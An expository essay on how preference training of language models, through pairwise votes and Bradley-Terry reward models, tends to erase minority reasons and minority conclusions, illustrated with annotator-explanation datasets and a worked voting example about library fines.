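# Minority reasons and minority conclusions: what preference training erases

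## Conclusions, reasons and the steps of preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model to favour the kinds of response that people chose when they compared several. Together with other methods, it turns a program that merely continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The people who make the choices disagree with one another. Some reject the answer that most people give, while others accept it for an unusual reason.

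Take the question whether a public library should charge fines for late books, and suppose that a hundred residents of a town answer it like this:

| Answer | Residents |
|---|---|
| Abolish the fines, because they keep poor families away from the library. | 70 |
| Abolish the fines, because a fine works like a price, and borrowers who have paid it stop feeling that they owe the book back. | 8 |
| Keep the fines, because poor families depend most on the shelves and lose most when books stay out. | 13 |
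| Keep the fines, because a fine works like a price, and a borrower who needs more time can buy it. | 9 |

A conclusion is the verdict, stance or answer that a response reaches, such as abolishing the fines or keeping them. A reason is a consideration that someone offers for a conclusion. Keeping the fines is a minority conclusion, one that few people in the relevant group hold. The eight residents who would abolish the fines because fines work like a price have a minority reason, one that few people give for a conclusion that many hold. The nine who would keep the fines as a price also give an unusual reason, but we count them as holding a minority conclusion because their conclusion is itself rare. Both terms are relative to a group, so a conclusion that is rare among the people a company pays to compare responses may be common among its users.

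In court, a judge who rejects the result writes a dissent, and one who accepts it on other grounds writes a concurring opinion, which the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Glossary* defines as one that agrees with the result but "expresses a different analysis". The court publishes both. A simple tally of votes on library fines would record the 22 dissenters only as a number and count the eight concurring residents together with the seventy.

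The reason a person or a language model gives for an answer may not be what caused it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote while working through moral dilemmas with the justification they gave afterwards. On at least one dilemma in five, a model defended its decision with a different type of argument from the one in its reasoning. Studying the reasons in a model's output therefore shows what readers see, but provides only weak evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

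### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, the language model before any fine-tuning or preference training. Developers build it by having it predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text written by people with all sorts of opinions. A base model is bad at conversation. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and gets back more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

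In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. The model learns the question-and-answer format, along with whatever opinions and habits of argument the examples contain.

In the next step, comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people recognise a good response far more easily than they can specify one in advance (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The recipe OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022, which later work treats as the standard one, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

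Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, usually a modified copy of the fine-tuned language model that outputs a single score for each response. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two of them predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. In the usual version, equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that about 73% of choices will favour the higher-scoring response. The design assumes that annotators share an underlying judgement and that their disagreements are noise around it. Halpern and colleagues object that when people really do disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election under rules that nobody openly chose.

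In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Scores are only a stand-in for what people want, and a model with no restraint will drift towards text that scores well and serves people badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, which in this stage is the fine-tuned model. The training maximises

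average reward − (1 / optimisation pressure) × divergence from the starting model

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the two models differ, and is zero when they are identical. A larger optimisation pressure ties the model less closely to its starting point. The same number multiplies reward in the formula for the trained model. Readers who go to the literature should watch the notation: Lambert uses the letter beta for the weight on the penalty, so a large beta holds the model back, while Halpern and colleagues use beta for the pressure itself, so a large beta lets it go.

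Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. Because DPO uses the same kind of pairs, it also lacks any information the comparisons leave out.

In both versions, the feedback applies to the whole response. Feedback on a response about library fines covers its verdict, argument, tone and length together, without indicating which of these the annotator cared about. Training can therefore eliminate an unusual reason that no one objected to.

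Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model, before preference training begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through every stage and measured how much sixteen answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the version that reasons at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning on text from two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed only another 4 points. In the version that answers directly, which learned from broader data, fine-tuning removed 38 points and DPO removed 23. A view missing from a finished assistant may therefore have been lost before preference training.

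Not every model now gets much preference training. Developers increasingly reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much coding. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that builders of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning entirely. General-purpose assistants are still trained with both methods. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable rewards with preference reward models. A program can't check an answer about library fines, so training on questions of that kind still usually relies on human preferences or another model's imitation of them.

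### Four ways to lose a view

A view can disappear in preference training because a comparison records which response an annotator preferred but not the reason. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter of respondents. But among those who explained what they meant by truth, some wanted every side of a question laid out so that they could decide, some wanted expert consensus with sources, and some wanted facts that are unpopular or that others would censor. People with these different demands could choose the same response in a comparison and leave identical records. Two human coders reached only moderate agreement when sorting the free text into values (a kappa of 0.49), so the exact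 percentages are less reliable than the finding that one word covered incompatible demands. Respondents also separated what a system should do by default from what it should do on request, and a choice between two responses does not record that distinction either.

Other views appear in the data but are outvoted. If 78 of 100 annotators prefer the response in favour of abolishing the fines, the reward model gives that response the higher score, and the other 22 annotators' preferences only narrow the gap between the scores. Some developers remove even that effect by reducing each comparison to its majority label before training. When there are more than two responses, the scores roughly follow the Borda count, a voting method that favours broadly acceptable options.

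Minority reasons may not fare as badly in the vote as minority conclusions. Someone who wants the fines abolished for the sake of poor families will probably mark down a response that defends the fines, but may be happy with one that attacks them on other grounds. Many people might accept a reason that few would have thought of themselves. How annotators treat such responses is an important empirical question.

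A view can also survive training and still hardly ever appear. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses the term default collapse for a model that gives almost only one perspective when it isn't told which to take. The model may still be able to give the other views, in which case a user who asks for the case for library fines gets it. Asking works better for recovering conclusions than reasons, because anyone can ask for the opposite conclusion, but a user has to have thought of a particular unusual argument already to ask for it.

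The most serious loss occurs when a model cannot produce a view even on request. Dierking and colleagues tested how one-sided training affects steerability, their term for a model's ability to take up a stated perspective. Each question described an everyday decision with two possible actions, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models towards one side and saved copies along the way. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, and with further training they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model) and DPO produced the same two effects.

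Most of the failures looked like inability rather than refusal. When the models failed to follow an instruction, they usually also failed the simpler test of identifying which of the two actions matched the perspective described. The loss was reversible. In one of the models, a short round of training on that recognition task alone raised both abilities from near zero to over 90% and left its default largely unchanged. Because the experiment used a deliberately lopsided signal, its results do not estimate what has happened to any commercial assistant. It also tied each principle to one action, so the reason and the conclusion always changed together. It therefore cannot show whether a model would lose an unusual argument for a conclusion it still reached.

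### Splitting variety into two parts

To compare the two kinds of loss one needs a measure that keeps them apart. Entropy, the standard measure of variety in information theory, does this. It expresses how hard it is to guess the next answer drawn from a pile. If all the answers are the same, there is nothing to guess and the entropy is zero. Two equally common answers give an entropy of one bit, the amount that a single yes-or-no question settles, and four equally common answers give two bits. Uneven shares bring the figure down, because the guesser can bet on the favourite. For conclusions *c* that occur with probability *p(c)*, the formula is

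H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Now let each response have a conclusion C and a reason R. The probability of a particular pair is the probability of the conclusion times the probability of the reason among responses that reach that conclusion. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and averaging over all responses gives

H(C,R) = H(C) + H(R|C)

The total variety equals the variety of conclusions, H(C), plus the variety of reasons given the conclusion, H(R|C). H(R|C) is the average entropy of the reasons within each conclusion, weighted by how common each conclusion is. This equality is exact, whether or not reasons and conclusions are independent. In the library example, H(C) reflects the 78 to 22 split between conclusions, and H(R|C) reflects how each side divides between its two arguments.

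If the eight residents with the minority reason adopted the common one, H(C) would not change. Asking a model for its stance, even repeatedly, measures only H(C) and would miss this shift in reasons. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) took this type of measurement in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to versions of Llama 2, drew five responses to each, and sorted them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The preference-trained version gave more "both" responses, and its stance varied less from one response to the next. This count does not distinguish between "both" responses that rest on entirely different considerations.

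H(R|C) can fall even when no minority reason is lost. If the 22 defenders of the fines vanished, H(C) would drop to zero, but H(R|C) would also fall, because that camp was more evenly divided between its arguments than the majority was. It is safer to measure minority reasons by the entropy of reasons within the majority conclusion alone. A coder who separates twenty reasons will also find more variety than one who separates five, so the informative comparison is between two models, or between a model and a group of people, under the same sorting.

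Long responses also make it important to count reasons, not just responses. Lake and colleagues found that a single response from the trained model often covered material that the base model spread over several, so responses may resemble one another more closely while each contains more reasons. Their evidence suggests that most of what the trained model left out was unhelpful. However, GPT-4 judged helpfulness, and a judge that has itself undergone preference training may undervalue an odd but sound argument.

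### Rare answers and wrong answers

A fall in entropy isn't necessarily bad, because some rare answers are errors that training ought to remove. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety came from removing errors on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They compared the spread among all responses with the spread among the correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval (a set of programming problems), 38% on another programming set, 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. The rest of the loss came from mistakes disappearing.

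Varied reasons can also be a sign of faulty reasoning. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that a model may give the same answer every time but support it with contradictory explanations. When a problem has only one correct solution, such contradictions are a reason to distrust the model's reasoning.

A common answer is not necessarily correct. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that every model was less accurate when they took its most frequent answer out of sixteen than when they took a single answer.

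Contested questions have no such check, and a reward score does not supply one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The usual answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, but 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, is defensible on another reading. A low score for "1963" would look the same as a low score for a plain mistake. In the paper's study, three Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, and each could accept as many responses as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won majority acceptance, and picking a single winner would discard all but one of them.

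That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted about 65% of everything they read, and if they had accepted at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The written justifications are better evidence, since some connect a losing response to a coherent local or practical point of view.

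## What annotators agree on and what their labels leave out

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis, takes the premise as true, and chooses one of three labels: entailment (the hypothesis is most likely true), contradiction (it is most likely false) or neutral (it could be either). People argue about such questions far less than about library fines. But several research groups have asked annotators to explain their labels in writing, so the task is a good place to look for reasons that the labels don't record.

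In one item, the premise is "i get sick of winter just looking everything so dead i hate that" and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction. One pointed out that the speaker is "sick of winter, not summer", which takes both sentences to be about the same season. The other inferred from the remark about everything looking dead that the speaker "likely loves summer when everything is alive". Another annotator chose neutral, because someone who hates winter "may still complain of summer's heat". Counting labels groups the two contradictions together, but the second annotator's reasoning is closer to that of the annotator who chose neutral, since both considered how this speaker feels about summer.

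The item comes from LiveNLI, a dataset that Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) present in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*. They recruited 48 native English speakers and collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 items. "Ecologically valid" means that annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves, whereas in many earlier datasets people explained labels that someone else had supplied. The researchers found within-label variation in 16 items (about 13%), meaning that annotators chose the same label but gave very different reasons for it. Two explanations counted as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.

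The 13% doesn't apply to ordinary sentences, because the researchers picked 110 of the 122 items for having split earlier annotators over the label. The instructions, included in an earlier version of the paper, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023), also told annotators to add new information rather than just repeat the sentences, which probably made the explanations more varied. According to the same version, annotators chose a single label in 83% of responses, so most of the disagreement was between people, not within individuals who couldn't decide.

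### Sorting explanations into kinds

How much within-label variation a study finds depends on how it sorts the reasons. *LiTEx* (2025) introduced a scheme with eight categories:

| Category | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Two expressions referring, or not referring, to the same person or thing |
| Syntactic | A change in sentence structure that keeps the meaning |
| Semantic | Related word meanings, such as synonyms and opposites |
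| Pragmatic | What a speaker implies or presupposes |
| Absence of mention | The premise's silence about something in the hypothesis |
| Logical structure conflict | A logical constraint, such as "only" or "none" |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts, such as fire being hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Social norms and likely causes, such as the custom against wearing white to a funeral |

A trained annotator applied the scheme to 1,002 items, each with three explanations for one label. On 613 of them (61%), the explanations fell into more than one category. This is far above LiveNLI's 13%, but explanations in different categories can differ only slightly. "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as a logical conflict and "Tall and short are not the same" counts as semantic, though few people would call these two different arguments. The people who wrote the explanations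 were also justifying a label they had not chosen.

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the eight categories to LiveNLI and to a second dataset, VariErr. Four annotators labelled about 500 VariErr items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they assigned. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026, *Fine-Grained Perspectives*).

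Category agreement is the share of annotator pairs (six pairs for four annotators) whose explanations fall into the same category. When all four annotators chose the same label, category agreement averaged 0.76 in VariErr and 0.62 in LiveNLI. So about a quarter of the pairs in VariErr and more than a third in LiveNLI gave different kinds of reasons for the same label. The LiveNLI average covers only about 25 items, because its annotators rarely all chose the same label.

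The two scores are raw shares, not corrected for chance matches, which are common because annotators who choose neutral tend to explain that the premise doesn't mention something. This makes agreement on reasons look better than it is. So does the breadth of the categories. In one item that appears in both datasets, the premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches were unrealistic. Two LiveNLI annotators chose contradiction. One reasoned that people who write about a topic usually know enough to form sensible opinions, and the other that the author had given evidence. Hong and colleagues count these explanations as a match because both fall under inferential knowledge, though a reader could easily accept one and reject the other.

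### The same reason with different labels

The item about hunches also produced the opposite pattern, in which annotators gave nearly the same reason for different labels. A third LiveNLI annotator who chose contradiction wrote only that "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." The fourth chose neutral and wrote that the premise gives no information about how plausible the hunches were.

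Annotators who chose different labels often gave similar kinds of reasons. On items where the four annotators used all three labels between them, category agreement was still 0.50 in VariErr and 0.54 in LiveNLI, and the LiveNLI score was only 0.08 lower than for unanimous items. Label counts can therefore exaggerate disagreement as well as hide it.

However, an annotator's reasons are a better guide to their label than the label is to their reasons. After correcting for chance, Hong and colleagues found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason agreed on the label more reliably than annotators who chose the same label agreed on the kind of reason. Part of this difference comes from the scheme used to categorise reasons, since a category such as absence of mention already leans towards one label.

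These datasets show that annotators commonly choose the same label for different reasons, even on a task with three answers and little at stake. None of them can show how rare a particular reason is, because four annotators are too few, and VariErr's were three master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. The reasons also concern how to read a sentence, and people's reasons for a moral or political view may vary either more or less.

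### The same annotator with different evidence

A person can also keep a label and change the reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 items that earlier annotators had labelled neutral, each with a photo caption as its premise. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph, each time giving a label, an explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6.

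The photograph did not reduce disagreement overall, even though it contains details that the caption leaves out. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. Confidence also stayed fairly high where people disagreed, averaging about 4.7 on items that split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous ones. If disagreement were mostly noise around a shared judgement, as it is in the standard reward model, the people who disagreed would probably be much less sure of themselves.

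The researchers then compared the explanations for the 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. With five annotators per item, this gave 850 pairs of explanations, each pair from one person. Both the label and the rationale changed in 414 pairs, and both stayed the same in 234. In another 157, the annotator kept the label but changed the rationale. The rationale therefore changed in about 40% of the pairs that kept their label and that the coders could classify. A second coder checked 101 pairs and agreed with the first on 89% (a kappa of 0.74, which is good agreement after correction for chance).

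This study compares the same annotator across two kinds of evidence rather than two people looking at the same evidence, so the 157 pairs are not cases of a minority reason. Some of the change was unavoidable, because an annotator who can see the photograph can no longer argue from what the caption leaves out. The result is still relevant to what labels record, because if a person's reasons can change while the label stays the same, a dataset of labels would not show the change.

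### From labels to preferences

A vote between two chatbot responses has the same limitation and can leave out more, because a response can contain several arguments.

Some datasets include annotators' reasons as well as their votes. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a public collection of over 40,000 comparisons, the chip company Nvidia asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) print the guidelines in the paper of the same name. The guidelines prescribe the opening sentence of each justification, discourage phrases like "I think that", and rank the considerations that should decide a preference: overall helpfulness, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language. An annotator who liked a response because it made an unfamiliar argument would have to present this as a point about, say, completeness.

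The justifications reflect the guidelines. About half contain a word the researchers associate with correctness, such as "accurate", and about half contain one they associate with coherence, such as "clear". Nearly a third mention length or detail. The researchers acknowledge that searching for keywords misses a good deal. But annotators who give these reasons are rating the response as a piece of work, and their reasons would rarely reveal whether they agreed with its argument.

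Three to five people judge each comparison. The researchers keep only the three votes that agree most closely, which removes outliers, and they discard the whole comparison if even those three differ by more than two points on the rating scale. They argue that such a gap suggests an overly subjective task or an annotator who missed something important. This argument is more reasonable for a coding question than for a contested one. Their conventional reward models then learn only from the averaged score and ignore every justification, common or rare.

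Training on annotators' reasons would not automatically preserve the unusual ones. In hate-speech detection, annotators often highlight the words that led them to a label, and developers train models to attend to those words. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, object that the standard method keeps only the words that a majority highlighted. Reasons are then decided by the same kind of vote as conclusions. Highlights are also a poor record of reasons. In an example from *LiTEx*, two people highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", for different reasons. One thought that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

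### CoVal and the cost of deleting criteria

Votes leave out much of annotators' reasoning, and developers may not be able to detect this gap by checking how well a model predicts votes. The best evidence for this comes from CoVal, a dataset that OpenAI published in January 2026.

For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects. For every prompt, participants ranked four responses. They then rated six ready-made criteria for a good response, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. No one else saw the added criteria, so each has a rating only from the person who wrote it. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

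They released the criteria in two versions, a full set and a core set. The full set has an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, some of which contradict one another. To make the core set, the researchers used language models and human review to merge criteria that repeated the same idea, then kept up to four compatible criteria per prompt with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts have four.

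Either version can score a response. With the core set, the score is the share of criteria that the response meets. With the full set, each criterion that the response meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and the researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root makes popularity count for little. A criterion that sixteen people rated has only twice the weight of one that a single person wrote and rated equally highly. The full set is therefore rather generous to lone opinions, and one might expect its scores to differ noticeably from those of the core set.

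To test how well the scores predict preferences, the researchers took 140 of the prompts and had 982 people, 297 of them new participants, rank three responses to each. Two of the three responses were newly written. The researchers then averaged the rankings to get a crowd ordering for each prompt. The full set put 75% of response pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the core set 76%. The two sets agreed on about 90% of pairs.

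The loss was small. Three responses to each of 140 prompts make 420 pairs, and the two sets disagreed on about 42 of them. If ties are ignored, exactly one set must match the crowd on each of those pairs. The core set finished one percentage point ahead, so the crowd must have sided with it on about 23 and with the full set on about 19. The deleted criteria therefore predicted the crowd's choice no better than chance on the pairs where they changed the order.

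In the hiring example from the CoVal release, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants gave positive average ratings to warning about the legal penalties, pointing out the business advantages of women in leadership, and stating a clear moral objection to discrimination. The core set keeps the legal and commercial considerations and includes challenging the stereotype, but it drops the moral objection. A response could therefore earn full marks for discouraging discrimination without calling it wrong. The moral objection was probably not a minority reason among the participants, but its removal shows how a reason can disappear while the conclusion stays.

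The comparison between 0.75 and 0.76 has several limits. Pruning removed duplicates and low-rated criteria as well as unusual ones, and a criterion rated only by its author could in principle reach the core set with a high score. Hitzig and colleagues nevertheless describe the core set as often reflecting "the biases of dominant perspectives" among participants. The three test responses were also similar, since two were rewrites of the third, the crowd's earlier favourite. On the original four responses, which varied more, the full set matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core set on 58%. This suggests that pruning slightly reduces agreement with the crowd, although the full set had an advantage there because participants wrote their criteria after reading those responses. Finally, both sets predicted individual votes only a little over 60% of the time, so even criteria that match the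 crowd well leave many individual preferences unexplained.

Even with these reservations, the result suggests that developers can delete minority reasons with almost no loss in predicting preferences, so they can't tell from a reward model's accuracy that those reasons are missing. For example, the eight residents who would abolish library fines because a fine works like a price vote with the seventy whenever one response attacks the fines and another defends them. A reward model without their argument would predict all of those votes correctly. The omission could show up only in a comparison between two responses that oppose the fines on different grounds, and even there the seventy would outweigh the eight in any average.

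Models that write out their reasons before choosing can also make the right choice for flawed reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini matched human choices about equally often, although o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones far less. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) puts the probability of a correct choice with a flawed critique at 26% to 44% for three models.

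Pairwise training can pick up differences in how people explain a shared label if someone builds pairs with the same label but different explanations. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, paired explanations from VariErr annotators who had given an item the same label, marked one annotator's explanation as preferred, and trained small language models on the pairs with DPO. These models imitated that annotator better than models trained only on the annotator's own examples.

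### Invented reasons and writing habits

All of this evidence relies on what people wrote, and an annotator may choose a label by instinct and think of a respectable reason afterwards. This problem is most serious for the 1,002 items in *LiTEx*, where the writers explained a label they had been given. It is less serious in LiveNLI and VariErr, where the same person supplied the label and the explanation together, but the explanation can still be an afterthought. VariErr's second round doesn't rule this out, since an invented reason may still support its label. In CoVal, participants ranked the responses before they rated any criteria, and the six ready-made criteria may have suggested reasons to them.

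How damaging this is depends on what the reasons are used for. Anyone who wants to know what caused a vote should be cautious. But a reader who meets an argument in a chatbot's response can weigh it without knowing whether it influenced anyone's vote. The inference from dead foliage to a love of summer is just as sound or unsound if the annotator thought of it after voting. If labels and votes leave such considerations out, readers may lose them whether or not they influenced a vote.

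The other worry is that explanations differ because people write differently, which they do. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of VariErr's four annotators had written an explanation, using features such as its length, negations and hedging words. It was right 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A second classifier used the meaning of the label and explanation, with the item's content partly subtracted. It was right 57% of the time on single annotations and 96% when it averaged fifty annotations by the same person.

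Some of these habits affect which reasons annotators give as well as how they word them. In LiveNLI, one annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%. Two such people might notice the same things about an item but mention different ones. Habit therefore probably explains part of the gap between agreement on labels and agreement on reasons, and a mismatch in category isn't necessarily a difference of opinion.

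Differences in style between people can't easily account for the 157 pairs in the study of captions and photographs, because the same person wrote both explanations in each pair. The coders still found a different rationale behind an unchanged label.

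## How a reward model averages conflicting votes

A reward model learns from votes and must give each response a single score, even when voters disagree. Converting those votes into scores affects unusual reasons and unusual conclusions differently.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Suppose that each response x has a score r(x), and that an annotator perceives this score plus a random error and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability that x beats y is

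P(x beats y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x)) gives

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

so only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of one point gives the 73% mentioned earlier, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P(winner beats loser) over all the votes.

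If all annotators share the same underlying scores, enough votes will recover the gaps between them. If they don't, there are no true scores to recover, but the procedure still returns an answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that answer is in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects a vote but isn't in the reward model's data "hidden context". In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of the students who rate it come from wealthy families. These wealthier students vote against responses about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students, and the reward model learns to give those responses lower scores even though it has no data on anyone's income. An annotator's reason for a vote is also hidden context.

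Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when a reward model pools conflicting votes, its scores rank responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that it beats another response, averaged over all the responses it could face.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When training raises r(x) slightly, the quantity it is minimising changes in proportion to the difference between the predicted and actual average win rates of x. At the best fit no small change helps, so the two must be equal:

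average over y of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))) = average over y of P(x beats y)

The left side increases with r(x), and every response faces the same opponents. A response with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher score.

This holds for an idealised reward model trained on unlimited votes, where every pair of responses is equally likely to come up and each response's score can change without affecting the others.

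### A worked example

Suppose 50% of annotators want library fines abolished because fines keep poor families away, 20% want them abolished because a fine works like a price, and 30% want to keep them. The annotators compare three responses, one for each position. Everyone who wants abolition prefers either abolition response to the one for keeping the fines. The 30% who want to keep the fines don't care which argument the other side uses, so they split evenly when comparing the two abolition responses.

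| Response | Wins against poverty argument | Wins against price argument | Wins against keeping the fines | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish (poverty argument) | – | 65% | 70% | 0.675 | 1.07 |
| Abolish (price argument) | 35% | – | 70% | 0.525 | 0.64 |
| Keep the fines | 30% | 30% | – | 0.300 | 0 |

The scores come from the best Bradley-Terry fit, with the lowest score set to zero. The price argument has fewer supporters than keeping the fines, but it scores much higher because the 50% who want abolition for another reason also choose the price argument over keeping the fines. A minority reason can get votes from people who share its conclusion, while a minority conclusion gets votes only from its own supporters. The price argument doesn't get those extra votes against the poverty argument, and it loses that comparison.

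Those losses also lower the price argument's predicted win rate against the response for keeping the fines. The fitted model puts it at about 66%, although the true figure is 70%. With one score per response, the model can't reproduce all three percentages at once.

Suppose a share p of annotators accept the shared conclusion for the common reason, a share q accept it for the minority reason, and the rest reject it and are indifferent between the two reasons. The average win rates are then (1 + 3p + q)/4 for the common reason, (1 + p + 3q)/4 for the minority reason and 1 − p − q for the minority conclusion. The common reason leads the minority reason by (p − q)/2. The minority reason outranks the minority conclusion whenever 5p + 7q is greater than 3, which is always true if more than 60% of annotators accept the shared conclusion.

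| Annotators (poverty / price / keep) | Poverty argument | Price argument | Keep the fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 20% / 30%, as above | 0.675 | 0.525 | 0.300 |
| 70% / 8% / 22%, the original library vote | 0.795 | 0.485 | 0.220 |
| 42% / 10% / 48% | 0.590 | 0.430 | 0.480 |
| 50% / 20% / 30%, and the 30% all consider the price argument the better case for abolition | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 50% / 20% / 30%, and 45% of the poverty camp prefer the response for keeping the fines to the price argument | 0.675 | 0.413 | 0.413 |

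In the original library vote, an argument that 8% of residents hold has more than twice the win rate of a conclusion that 22% hold. The order can reverse in a closely divided group. When 48% want to keep the fines, the response in favor of keeping them ranks above the price argument, even though 52% of annotators would choose the price argument in a direct comparison.

The last two cases relax assumptions about what annotators care about. If the people who want to keep the fines all think the price argument is the better case for abolition, it ties with the poverty argument, so opponents of a conclusion can influence which reason for it ranks first. If nearly half of the people who favor the poverty argument dislike the price argument enough to vote for keeping the fines instead, the price argument scores no higher than the minority conclusion. A minority reason is therefore protected by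 its conclusion only if annotators care more about the conclusion than about the argument.

### Which responses face each other

A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues restate the theorem for the more realistic case in which some responses come up more often than others. The Borda count then becomes the win rate against a response drawn from that uneven pool. Language models usually write the responses that annotators compare, so a model that favours one argument will add many versions of it to the pool.

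Suppose 50% of voters favor the poverty argument, 10% favor the price argument and 40% favor keeping the fines. The price argument then has a win rate of 0.45, and keeping the fines has 0.40. Adding a reworded copy of the poverty argument to the pool lowers the price argument to 0.40, the same as keeping the fines, and a second copy lowers it to 0.375. Voters' preferences haven't changed, but the minority reason now ranks below the minority conclusion because it is compared with the stronger poverty argument three times. Keeping the fines loses to every abolition response by the same margin, so extra copies don't affect its win rate.

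Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward fitting has this weakness and propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. This requires a measure of how similar two responses are. If the measure mostly reflects topic and verdict, the method may treat the poverty and price arguments as near-copies and give them nearly the same score, whatever annotators think of them. A measure that distinguished between arguments would protect the price argument's score from repetition of the poverty argument.

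According to Halpern and colleagues, reducing each comparison to its majority label before training replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. This helps one minority in the group split 42%, 10% and 48%, because the price argument beats keeping the fines by 52 to 48 and so moves back above it. It hurts the minority conclusion, which loses both of its contests, so its 48% support adds nothing to its score.

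The votes also don't record how strongly anyone feels. In the Pell Grant example, wealthier students are mildly bored by the information and poorer students need it badly, but each vote counts the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. A Bradley-Terry model can distinguish full agreement, which produces a large gap, from an even split, which produces none, although Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a pooled reward can't. But the model can't distinguish an even split between people with strong opposing views from a group in which nobody cares. The 65% in the worked example is ambiguous in the same way, because it would be the same if 65% of annotators preferred the poverty argument and 35% preferred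 the price argument. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can resolve this, at least under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

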